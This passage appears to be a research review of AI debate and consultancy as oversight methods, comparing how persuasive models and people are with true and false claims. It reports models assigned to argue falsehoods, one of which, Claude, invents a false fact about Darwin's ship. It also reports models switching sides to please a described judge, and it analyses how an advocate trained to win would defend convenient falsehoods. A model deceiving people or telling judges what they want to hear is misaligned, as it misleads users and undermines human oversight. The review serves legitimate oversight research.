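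The models almost always gave the same answer when the wording stayed the same, so rewording the question was a much harder test of consistency. An answer that depends on the phrasing of the question isn't much of a belief, and an experimenter wouldn't learn much about insincerity by having a model argue against it.

The filter also changed the mix of questions. All four models had firm views on the 145 that remained, and some of these are hardly dilemmas. One is whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, and another is whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. On questions like these, the side a model believes in is also much easier to defend.

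Carro and colleagues describe their measure of belief as relatively weak. A model can give the same answer every time because it learned in training that this is the acceptable one. Some philosophers also treat accuracy as one test of whether a model has beliefs, but that test doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer.

### All four models did better with their own side

Every model debated every other model on all 145 questions. Each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides the second time. Each debate had three rounds, with about 200 words per turn, and the debaters had instructions not to concede. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was less capable than any of the debaters. It judged each debate twice, once with the arguments in each order. This produced 24 verdicts per question, or 3,480 in all.

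The overall ratings, which average zero, were as follows.

| Debater | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| o3 | 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | −35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88 |

When Carro and colleagues split these ratings by belief, all four models did better defending their own belief (an *aligned* stance) than arguing against it (a *misaligned* stance).

The researchers also ran sequential debates, in which the second debater could answer the first one's argument in the same round. Speaking second clearly helped in five of the six pairings, but debaters again did better when they argued for what they believed. This difference was fairly small for both o3 and Gemini, even though o3 was a much stronger debater than Gemini, so skill alone doesn't explain the size of the gap. Claude was almost as persuasive as o3 when both argued for their beliefs. Its lower overall rating came from the debates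 in which it argued against them.

The models also won more often with aligned stances in consultancy.

### Was it sincerity or the judge?

As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly favored the same stance regardless of who defended it. In the simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5 percent of its verdicts on each question went to one side. Coin tosses would have given about 58 percent, since one side usually gets ahead by chance in 24 tosses. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part.

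Side swaps keep this from favoring one model over another in the overall ratings, but they produce few decisive results. Removing ties left 185 results out of a possible 870 (six pairings with 145 questions each).

The bigger problem with the split by belief is that the judge was also a language model and probably shared many of the debaters' moral views. If all five models think that the trainer shouldn't invent certifications, a debater defending its own belief is also defending the judge's. It would win more often even if sincerity made no difference to its arguments.

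Questions on which the debaters disagree could separate the two effects. Suppose three equally skilled models debate a question. A and C believe the answer is yes, while B believes it is no. Let $a$ be the appeal that "yes" has for the judge whoever defends it, and let $\beta$ be the advantage of a sincere debater over an insincere one. When A defends "yes," the log-odds that it wins are

$$\text{against C, which is insincere} = a + \beta$$

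$$\text{against B, which is sincere} = a$$

The difference between them is $\beta$. If $a$ is 1.0 and $\beta$ is 0.4, A wins 80 percent of the time against C and 73 percent against B. The match between A and C alone would show a gap of 243 Elo points between aligned and misaligned stances, but sincerity accounts for only about 70 of those points. The published ratings pool questions on which the debaters agreed with questions on which they disagreed, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to sincerity.

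Another result suggests that the judge's preferences are the better explanation. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, without revealing which side the model believed. GPT-5-chat more often rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments also tended to attack the opponent more.

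Carro and colleagues call this a paradox. They note that lying takes effort for people and often makes their stories longer and more elaborate, but they doubt that this applies neatly to models. A simpler possible explanation is that a debater defending the less popular side has to answer more objections and needs more evidence to do so. In either case, lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the models' losses. If their arguments were at least as good and they still lost more often, the position they defended probably put them at a disadvantage.

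This isn't conclusive, because GPT-5-chat compared single arguments outside their debates and may have its own preferences. But it weakens the researchers' claim to have found support for the idea that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. Testing that claim would require asking the judge for its view before each debate, which they leave to future work.

### What the models chose when they could

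Before each sequential debate and consultancy, Carro and colleagues asked one model which side it wanted to defend. They also described a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief. In one case, the model had put duty ahead of retribution, and they described a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice.

The models often abandoned their own side when they read such a description, but rarely did otherwise. Claude and Gemini switched more readily as consultants, while the two OpenAI models switched more readily when they expected an opponent.

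The judge that decided the debates never saw the description and was told to be objective. A model that switched sides therefore gave up its own position to appeal to the person described, who was fictional.

The prompt told the model that its goal was to convince the judge, and agreeing with the judge is a sensible way to do that, so switching doesn't show that the original belief was shallow. The result does show that a study of sincerity needs assigned positions, because models that chose freely, with no judge described to them, would have produced almost no arguments against their own beliefs.

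### People come to believe the side they draw

Researchers can also compare sincere and insincere arguments from people, for example by asking advisers to argue for or against their own answer. With people, however, being assigned a side can change what they believe.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries, and many had years of experience. In each round, the organizers announced a motion and randomly assigned teams to argue for or against it. The teams had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't do any research.

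The researchers surveyed the debaters at the start of the tournament, after the 15 minutes of preparation, and after the hour-long debate. They paid for accurate answers, so debaters had a reason to report what they really thought.

One set of questions concerned facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 percent of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. Debaters also estimated how likely the side in favor of the motion was to win most of the other debates on it. Because this excluded their own debate, the answer reflected their confidence in the case rather than in their own ability.

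At the start of the tournament, the two groups had the same average beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion rated facts that favored it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate and a small one afterward. The average effect across all three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory experiments.

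Hearing the other side didn't remove the gaps. After the debate, the factual gap was 5.1 points. The confidence gap, which the researchers remeasured only at the online tournaments, went from 6.9 to 7.9 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, since they could name 25 percent more arguments for the other side than before. At the online tournaments, about 80 percent of the post-debate factual gap remained in a survey on the second day.

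Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience had a smaller factual gap than the rest (about 4 points, compared with 10), but the two groups were equally biased in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

Some of the effect came from how debaters prepared. On average, they thought of almost one more argument for their assigned side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14 percent of the factual gap and 44 percent of the confidence gap. Debaters apparently failed to account for their one-sided search for arguments.

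There is weak evidence that human debaters also do better when they agree with their assigned side. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to favor the side they were assigned, but the difference was only marginally significant.

In an assigned-position experiment, a debater who starts out insincere may therefore become less so while preparing. The change is modest. The 7.2 points are the gap between the two sides, so the average debater moved by about half that, and few would have changed their minds completely. But any movement toward the assigned side makes aligned and misaligned debaters more alike, so a comparison based on their original beliefs would understate the effect of sincerity.

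### Do models persuade themselves too?

The closest test on a model used essays instead of debates. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. They described the rating as an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay. Even when they dictated which essay to write, GPT-4o rated Putin 3.2 standard deviations higher after a favorable essay than after an unfavorable one. The difference rose to 4.2 standard deviations when they told the model it could choose freely but hinted at which essay would be more useful.

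Comparing these figures with the much smaller quarter of a standard deviation in human debaters is misleading, because the standard deviation for people reflects how much they differ from one another, while GPT-4o's reflects how much one model varies between runs. Runs of one model usually vary far less than people do, so a moderate shift in the ratings can be many standard deviations.

Researchers also dispute the cause. A critical commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reports that GPT-4o's ratings follow the tone of an essay in its prompt even when the model didn't write it. On that account, the model is responding to text in its prompt rather than adjusting its attitudes to match its own behavior. Lehr and colleagues reject this in their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), citing new data. Under either explanation, a model's stated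 belief can change after it writes an argument, so asking for it after a debate would not reliably reveal what the model believed at the start.

In a debate, the conversation also contains the opponent's arguments, which may persuade a model to change its view. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models that disagreed about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a risky request. Each defended its own view for ten rounds. Afterward, GPT-5 switched to the opposing answer 55 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 25 percent of the time. These models often moved away from the side they argued for, unlike human debaters, who had moved toward theirs. Because models disagree on these questions, their views may have been less firm than those in the study by Carro and colleagues, which had filtered out unstable answers.

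In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned sides in 60 policy debates among ten models and privately asked each debater to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate was 73 percent after the opening speeches and 83 percent by the end, although two opponents' chances should average 50 percent. When models debated copies of themselves, the average still rose from 64 to 75 percent.

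This resembles the human debaters' growing confidence, but a model may expect to win because it overrates its own performance, even if it doesn't believe its side is right. Schwardmann and colleagues ruled out that explanation for human debaters by asking them about debates in other rooms. Asking models the same question would test whether it applies to them.

None of these experiments asked a model which side it believed after it had argued an assigned side, so it is untested whether assigned debates change models' beliefs as they change people's. Carro and colleagues measured beliefs outside the debates, which kept the arguments from influencing the answers, but those answers can't show whether a model's belief had changed by the final round.

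## Advisers assigned true or false answers in conversations with people

Jones and colleagues ran four consultancy experiments, in which the adviser had no opponent. Before each conversation, they recorded what the listener believed and, when the adviser was also a person, what the adviser believed. The listener answered the question again afterward, and the adviser succeeded if the listener chose the adviser's assigned answer.

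Each of the 30 questions has two possible answers, and the intuitive one is often wrong. One question is which way a helium balloon in a car moves, relative to the car, when the car accelerates forward. The correct answer is forward. In another, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, but many people say day 5. In a trial run, 90 students answered 47 percent of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

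Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser agreed with the participant's first answer in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two and in the fifth. The first three experiments had 671 student participants, with GPT-4.5 as the adviser. The fourth had 386 adults recruited online, with either GPT-5 or another participant as the adviser. The models were allowed to lie. The participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

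### Separating truth from track record

An adviser that has been right four times may persuade someone in the fifth conversation because of its reputation. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 defended a false answer in every final conversation. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, it persuaded 67 percent of those for whom it had been right four times and 21 percent of those for whom it had been wrong four times, a difference of 46 points due to its track record alone. Among participants who got no such feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, with no detectable difference between them.

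If the researchers had compared all true claims with all false ones, they would have attributed some of this effect to the truth. They therefore used only each participant's first conversation, when the adviser had no record yet, and the final conversation in the first, second and fourth experiments, where a random draw decided whether the adviser defended the truth, regardless of its record. They also left out conversations in which the listener already agreed with the adviser.

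That left 677 conversations with model advisers, who succeeded 81 percent of the time with true claims and 71 percent with false ones.

| Conversations | Number | Listeners' average confidence | Success with true claims | Success with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 290 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| Final | 387 | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Both | 677 | 65% | 81% | 71% |

The overall difference is 0.55 in log-odds (p = 0.011), but nearly all of it comes from the first conversations. In the first two experiments, the final conversation was about a question the listener was unsure of, and being right helped the adviser little. Jones and colleagues fitted a model to estimate how the difference depends on the listener's confidence.

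| Listener's initial confidence | Success with true claims | Success with false claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence made listeners harder to persuade, much more so when they were right than when they were wrong. The pooled difference of 10 points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and an experiment that used only questions people were unsure of would have found almost no difference. Participants were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their initial answers, and 45 percent of those answers were wrong.

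The pooled analysis was exploratory. In the tests they had planned in advance, the researchers found no truth advantage in the first experiment (76 percent success with true claims and 82 percent with false ones) but did find one in the fourth, where listeners were confident.

### True claims always met a listener who was wrong

Each question had only two answers, and in these conversations the adviser always argued for the one the listener had not chosen. Everyone who heard a defense of the true answer had therefore started out wrong, while the other listeners had started out right. The 17-point difference could reflect differences between these two groups of listeners as well as between true and false claims.

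Matching listeners on confidence doesn't make them equally able to spot a bad argument, because they may have very different reasons for being confident. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the jar was half full on day 9 has probably worked it out, and can check an argument for day 5 against that reasoning. Someone equally sure of day 5 may have just divided ten by two.

The third experiment suggests that people who start out right aren't simply more stubborn. Some participants saw a one-line hint naming an answer, with no reasons and no conversation. Among those who got no feedback, true hints succeeded 25 percent of the time and false hints 32 percent, although the true hints again went to people who were wrong and the false ones to people who were right. In conversations, the figures were 81 and 48 percent. Knowing the right answer seems to have helped listeners mainly when there was an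 argument to test. (These figures come from the first four questions, where an adviser's record and its current claim go together, but track record had no detectable effect without feedback.)

Another way to deal with the problem is to use listeners who haven't taken a side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for it or against it, so both sides faced the same kind of listener. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly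 in size, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that truth hardly matters when listeners are at 50 percent confidence. But belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one.

Costello and colleagues also found that an advantage for the truth can come from the adviser's instructions. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracies by 11.9 points when it was free to lie. When told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points, but it still lowered belief by about 11 points when arguing against the conspiracies. It was still defending an assigned position under this instruction, but it made up much less evidence. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for the conspiracies.

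### GPT-5 and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues paired some participants with each other and randomly chose which one would be the adviser. They didn't tell listeners whether their adviser was a person or a model. Listeners were about 90 percent confident in their initial answers to the final question.

| Adviser | Final conversations | Success with true claims | Success with false claims | Difference in log-odds | p |
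|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 123 | 65% | 33% | 1.28 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | 140 | 78% | 63% | 0.86 | 0.060 |

The truth advantage was about twice as large for people as for GPT-5 in percentage points (32 against 15), but only about one and a half times as large in log-odds, which account for GPT-5's higher success rates. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it remains unclear whether GPT-5 depends less on being right than people do.

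GPT-5's lead in persuasive skill is much clearer. It succeeded about as often with false claims as people did with true ones. Across all five conversations, including those where the listener already agreed, GPT-5 succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people.

Human advisers often argued poorly for the truth because they didn't know why the answer they were defending was correct. They made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they defended a true claim, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. One defended the correct answer about the balloon by saying that helium "makes it defy gravity." Another wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall."

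Human advisers also gained little from earlier correct answers. They succeeded in 51 percent of final conversations after giving four correct answers and 45 percent after giving two correct and two incorrect ones, compared with 90 and 55 percent for GPT-5. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers may not have received credit for their correct answers because their explanations were weak.

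### Falsehoods that the adviser believed

The human advisers answered the same questions before they learned which answers they would defend. They had to argue against their own initial answer in 48 percent of conversations, which makes it possible to compare sincere and insincere advocates for both true and false answers.

| | Adviser believed the assigned answer | Adviser didn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
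| Assigned answer true | 56% | 74% |
| Assigned answer false | 43% | 26% |

The first column is the closest these experiments come to free choice, since people who can choose usually defend what they believe. True claims did 13 points better than false ones in that column, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and 48 points better in the second column (p < 0.001). Random assignment averages the two, so the 33 percent success rate for false claims may understate how persuasive people are when they believe the false claim they are defending.

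The evidence for this is thin. The table divides 123 conversations among four groups, but Jones and colleagues don't give the size of each group. If the groups were about equal, each had around 31 conversations, and the 17-point difference between believed and disbelieved falsehoods has a margin of error of about 23 points. The test of whether the truth advantage depends on the adviser's belief was borderline in the final conversations (p = 0.051). It was significant across all conversations in which adviser and listener disagreed (p = 0.029), but in the earlier ones the truth of a claim is confounded with the adviser's track record.

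Overall, advisers were about as persuasive when they believed their assigned answer (50 percent success) as when they didn't (48 percent). Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard, mentally or socially, to argue well for something they think is false. That would explain the 26 percent, but not why advisers did best when arguing for true answers to questions they had initially gotten wrong.

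The listeners' initial answers may explain some of the pattern. Advisers always had to argue against the listener's answer, so an adviser who didn't believe the assigned answer had started with the same answer as the listener. In the 26 percent group, both had started out right, so the question may have been easy and any false answer hard to defend. In the 74 percent group, both had started out wrong, and an adviser who had made the same mistake may have known what needed correcting. The researchers randomized which answer each adviser defended, but not what the adviser believed, which they couldn't control. Their statistical model allowed for differences between questions, which deals with only part of this problem.

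Advisers' reluctance could also have lowered the 26 percent. Human advisers conceded in 10 of the final conversations. If all 10 were in that group and all failed, the advisers who kept arguing succeeded about 38 percent of the time, close to the 43 percent for sincere falsehoods.

This comparison isn't possible with the model conversations. The true answer was also the one the model would have given by itself, so its apparent advantage when arguing for the truth may come partly from arguing for its own view, as with the debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues.

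### How often the advisers conceded

Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label concessions in the transcripts and found the same imbalance as Khan and colleagues. Model advisers conceded in 8.0 percent of conversations when defending a false answer and in one of 1,467 conversations when defending a true one.

All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations, so outright concession can't explain why it did better with true claims than with false ones. The fourth experiment left out six questions that had produced many concessions, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of its false-side conversations on the remaining questions, so the change of model probably caused most of the drop in concessions. People conceded in 39 of 614 conversations, or 6.4 percent.

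The sourdough question accounted for 48 percent of the models' concessions, while 11 of the 30 questions produced none. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54 percent of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5 on that question. It conceded more often as a session went on, from 1.9 percent of false-side conversations at the start to 13.3 percent by the fifth conversation. In 14 conversations, it corrected a listener who already agreed with it.

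Advisers who conceded nearly always failed to persuade the listener. When the listener had started out disagreeing, model advisers succeeded 8 percent of the time if they conceded and 71 percent if they didn't. Removing the 12 conversations that contained a concession from the pooled 677 raises the success rate for false claims from 71 to 73 percent and lowers the truth advantage from 0.55 to 0.43 in log-odds. The p-value rises from 0.011 to 0.053, which makes the change look more important than it is. The standard error of the original estimate is about 0.22, almost twice the drop in the truth advantage.

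As with debaters that concede, the lower figure may itself be biased. Models defending falsehoods conceded in 11.0 percent of conversations when the listener disagreed at the start and in 2.6 percent when the listener agreed. Some models may have conceded because the listener argued well, and excluding those listeners leaves the false side with people who are easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues therefore treat the lower figure as a minimum for advisers who can't concede.

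Some advisers also neither argued for their assigned answer nor explicitly gave it up. Jones and colleagues found that advisers failed to follow the instructions in 3.5 percent of model conversations and 9.1 percent of human ones. Their label for concessions had covered only about a third of these cases. Excluding the rest as well left the estimate at 0.43 and made the dependence on the listener's confidence slightly stronger.

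### Quiz-takers with money at stake

The participants in these experiments had no financial reason to get the answers right. By contrast, Liu, Salvi, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, offered £10 bonuses to the most accurate quiz-takers and the most successful human persuaders. Their first study had 1,242 participants. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others discussed each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz-taker toward the right or wrong answer.

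The persuaders knew the correct answers, except to questions about future events, for which they saw only a recent trend. Most of their false claims were therefore deliberate. For example, Claude told one quiz-taker that Darwin's ship was the Endeavour and that people confuse it with the Beagle, which was the correct answer.

Quiz-takers chose Claude's assigned answer 88.6 percent of the time when that answer was right and 45.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 percent. These differences are much larger than the 10 points in the pooled results from Jones and colleagues, but they partly reflect what the quiz-takers already knew. People working alone were right 70.2 percent of the time and wrong about 30 percent, so quiz-takers would have favored the right answer even without persuasion.

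The table compares quiz-takers' accuracy with that of people who worked alone. The last two columns show how far, in log-odds, each persuader moved accuracy in the intended direction. The DeepSeek v3 results come from a follow-up study with 559 new participants and a somewhat different set of questions.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Steered right | Steered wrong | Shift toward right | Shift toward wrong |
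|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The two effects are almost equal in log-odds. They differ in percentage points because accuracy started at 70 percent and had less room to rise than to fall. Human persuaders were also about equally effective in both directions (7.8 points each way). DeepSeek had a larger effect when it argued for wrong answers than when it argued for correct ones.

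Whether Claude had a larger effect when arguing for right or wrong answers depended on the questions. When Liu, Salvi and colleagues excluded 12 questions that more than 90 percent of people had answered correctly on their own, Claude's effect became larger for right answers (15.3 points) than for wrong ones (10.9). These studies show no consistent advantage for the truth after accounting for what the quiz-takers already knew, even though the quiz-takers had money at stake.

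When Claude argued for wrong answers, its success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, even though quiz-takers learned the correct answers only at the end. Its success rate with right answers showed no clear decline. Quiz-takers who had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later suggestions 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for other quiz-takers. Some of them may have been skeptical from the start, but the same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference to how often quiz-takers followed later suggestions.

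Jones and colleagues found no such loss of trust without feedback. Many of the quiz questions may have been easy enough for people to catch a lie by themselves. One asked whether New Zealand or the invented country of New Tasmania lies southeast of Australia. Across both kinds of assignment, Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than people on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point with each later question, to about 4 points on the tenth.

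## Experiments in which the model chooses its side

The students who talked to GPT-4.5 and the quiz-takers who talked to Claude heard falsehoods because an experimenter had assigned the model to defend them. Outside experiments, a model usually picks the answer it defends. Experiments that assign answers at random don't measure how often a model would choose to defend a wrong answer, which wrong answers it would pick, or how well it would argue for them.

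Assignment fixes the first at half of all cases, although capable models answer most test questions correctly. It also gives the model a wrong answer to defend on every question, including those it would never get wrong. And a model may argue badly for a falsehood it didn't choose, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. Its low success rate there may say little about how it would defend its own mistakes. (The human advisers studied by Jones and colleagues seemed to do better with falsehoods they believed, though the evidence was thin.)

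### One advocate and ten questions

Suppose a single advocate argues ten questions before a judge. The judge usually recognizes the truth on eight of them, but the wrong answer is easier to defend on the other two.

| | Judge accepts a right answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary questions | 90% | 20% |
| Two misleading questions | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 32% |

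When the advocate's side is assigned at random, the judge is correct in 80 percent of the cases where the advocate argues for the truth and 68 percent of those where it argues against it, or 74 percent overall. If the advocate always argues for the truth, the judge is correct 80 percent of the time.

An advocate that wants to win will defend the right answer to the eight ordinary questions and the wrong answer to the two misleading ones. The share of correct verdicts is then

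$$\frac{8 \times 0.90 + 2 \times 0.20}{10} = 0.76$$

This advocate wins 88 percent of its cases. It wins 80 percent of those in which it argues for the wrong side, but in an experiment that assigned sides at random, that rate would be 32 percent.

Suppose instead that all ten questions had the average win rates. Random assignment would produce the same results as before. The advocate would win 80 percent of the time with the correct answer and 32 percent with the wrong one, and 74 percent of verdicts would be correct. But the win-seeking advocate would now always defend the correct answer, so the judge would be correct 80 percent of the time, up from 76 percent in the earlier example. Average win rates therefore don't determine how often the judge is correct when the advocate chooses its side.

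Win rates for each question would help, but it takes about 20 consultancies per side to distinguish a 40 percent win rate from an 80 percent one with any confidence. They also predict the free-choice result only if the advocate argues equally well for answers it chose and answers it was assigned. If it won 95 percent of the time with the falsehoods it chose, instead of 80 percent, the judge would be correct 73 percent of the time, which is worse than with random assignment.

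An honest advocate could produce the same 76 percent. If the two misleading questions also misled the advocate, it would sincerely defend the wrong answers, and the verdicts would match the win-seeker's. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to ask the model for its answers before the debate, with nothing at stake. The win-seeker is a realistic case, since the models tested by Carro and colleagues often switched sides to suit a judge described to them.

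### Trusting the advocate's choice

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting a model choose its side and training it to be convincing. The model picks one of two answers and justifies it, an evaluator estimates how likely that answer is to be correct, and the estimate becomes the model's reward. After training, people would simply trust the model's choice.

A toy model shows why this might work. Suppose that the argument for the right answer has an average convincingness of $\mu_R$ and the argument for the wrong one a slightly lower average, $\mu_W$. Each argument also has a random component, $\varepsilon_R$ or $\varepsilon_W$, which is large compared with the difference between the averages. In a debate, the judge picks the right answer when

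$$\mu_R + \varepsilon_R > \mu_W + \varepsilon_W$$

If the right answer is on average 0.1 more convincing than the wrong one, and each side's random component has a standard deviation of 1, the right answer wins the debate 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. But a single advocate that can't predict the random components does best by always choosing the right answer, since it is more convincing on average, so anyone who trusts that choice will be right every time.

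The result depends on the advocate being unable to predict the random components. If it could predict them perfectly, it would pick whichever argument was going to be more convincing, and its choice would be right 53 percent of the time, the same as the debate. In the ten questions above, the advocate can predict which side is more likely to win. Always arguing for the truth wins 80 percent of the time, and switching sides on the two misleading questions wins 88 percent, so training would reward switching. Even then, the advocate's choice would be right on eight of the ten questions, slightly better than the judge's 76 percent.

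Later studies have used "open consultancy" more loosely, for any consultancy in which the advocate chooses its side, with or without the training. Recchia and colleagues note that even without the training, open consultancy has been hard to beat reliably.

### Sorting old consultancies by what the model believed

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared assigned and chosen sides on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models, the weakest of which was Gemma 7B.

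The questions fell into three groups. In the extractive group, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, as in the QuALITY experiments. In the closed group, which included math, logic and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The multimodal group had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

With assigned sides, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies in all three groups. Compared with answering alone, reading a debate helped most judges on extractive questions but had little or no benefit on closed ones, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse on closed questions after reading a debate between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

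They also used one-turn debates to rate five debaters separately on right and wrong answers, as in the tournament by Khan and colleagues. All five had a truth advantage, and it was clearest on closed questions. But it rose only slightly with skill on extractive questions and showed no clear trend on closed ones, so the tournament's main finding may not extend far beyond reading comprehension. (Their Elo formula divides by 500 instead of 400, which means that a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 61 percent chance of winning rather than 64.)

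For open consultancy, the researchers reused existing consultancies. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly and kept only the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched its direct answer. The last column below is calculated from the number of questions in each group.

| Questions | Gemini's own answer was right | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 88% | about 46 of 384 |
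| Closed | 84% | about 102 of 640 |
| Multimodal | 71% | about 37 of 128 |

Judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A judge like this can't improve on simply trusting the consultant. If the consultant is right with probability $c$ and the judge accepts its answer with probability $w$ either way, then

$$\text{judge accuracy} = cw + (1-c)(1-w)$$

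On closed questions, where $c$ is 0.84, a judge that accepts 90 percent of answers would be correct 77 percent of the time. To reach 84 percent, it would have to accept every answer.

The weak judges seem to have come close to doing that. In the first version of the results, the filter mistakenly used the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's to decide which consultancies to keep. After the researchers corrected this, the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to roughly what Gemini Pro 1.5 achieved by answering alone.

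In open consultancy, judges accepted right answers about as often as in the assigned version, but they accepted wrong answers more often. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions Gemini got wrong were harder than average, while random assignment had spread the wrong answers over both easy and hard questions. The two misleading questions in the ten-question example represent the questions Gemini got wrong.

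Better arguing can't explain the difference, because Gemini wrote all of these arguments under assignment and the filter only selected among them. The comparison therefore reproduces how often the model would be wrong, and on which questions, but it can't show whether a model argues better for a falsehood when it chooses that side itself. It also assumes that Gemini would choose to defend the answer it gave, and a model trained to win might choose differently.

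The model also had only two answers to choose from for each question, the right one and one wrong one, usually drawn at random from the other options. A model that can write any answer might make a mistake that isn't on the list, or find a falsehood that is easier to defend.

### An opponent that still has to disagree

Kenton and colleagues applied a similar filter to their debates. In "open debate," one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model would give by itself. The other has to defend the remaining answer, even if the protagonist is right.

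The open debates were almost exactly the same as the ordinary ones, except that one debater was labeled the protagonist. The researchers have clarified that accuracy was therefore nearly identical in the two formats, and that they didn't try a "fully open" version in which both debaters could pick the same answer. The label matters only when the results are split by whether the protagonist was right.

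Under that split, debate did better where the model was wrong. Judges noticed the protagonist's wrong answers much more often than a consultant's, though they also rejected somewhat more right answers. Overall, open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on extractive questions. On closed and multimodal questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, but weaker judges did worse with debate on the closed questions.

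Debate can give much higher judge accuracy than consultancy when sides are assigned and lose that lead when the model chooses its side, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model is right on 84 percent of questions. In consultancy, the judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 95 percent of wrong ones. In debate, the judge is correct on 85 percent of the questions the model gets right and 55 percent of those it gets wrong.

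| How the advocate gets its side | Consultancy accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 50% | 80% |
| Its own choice | 81% | 80% |

Debate accuracy doesn't change, because someone defends each answer in either case. The consultancy score rises by 31 points, although the judge is no better at telling right from wrong and catches only 5 percent of the consultant's mistakes. If the aim is to avoid rewarding a model for mistakes, debate is still much better here, since the judge catches 55 percent of them. This difference is hard to see in overall accuracy because the model makes few mistakes.

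### Consultants who were right 92.5 percent of the time

Debate's lead did shrink in a study that let consultants choose their side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues first assigned sides at random in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. GPT-4o argued about whether Covid claims were true in 448 consultancies and 448 debates before 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views of the pandemic and half skeptical ones.

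Judges were right in 70.1 percent of debates and 60.0 percent of consultancies, a 10.0-point advantage for debate, calculated from unrounded figures. The advantage was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among skeptics, though the advantage among skeptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

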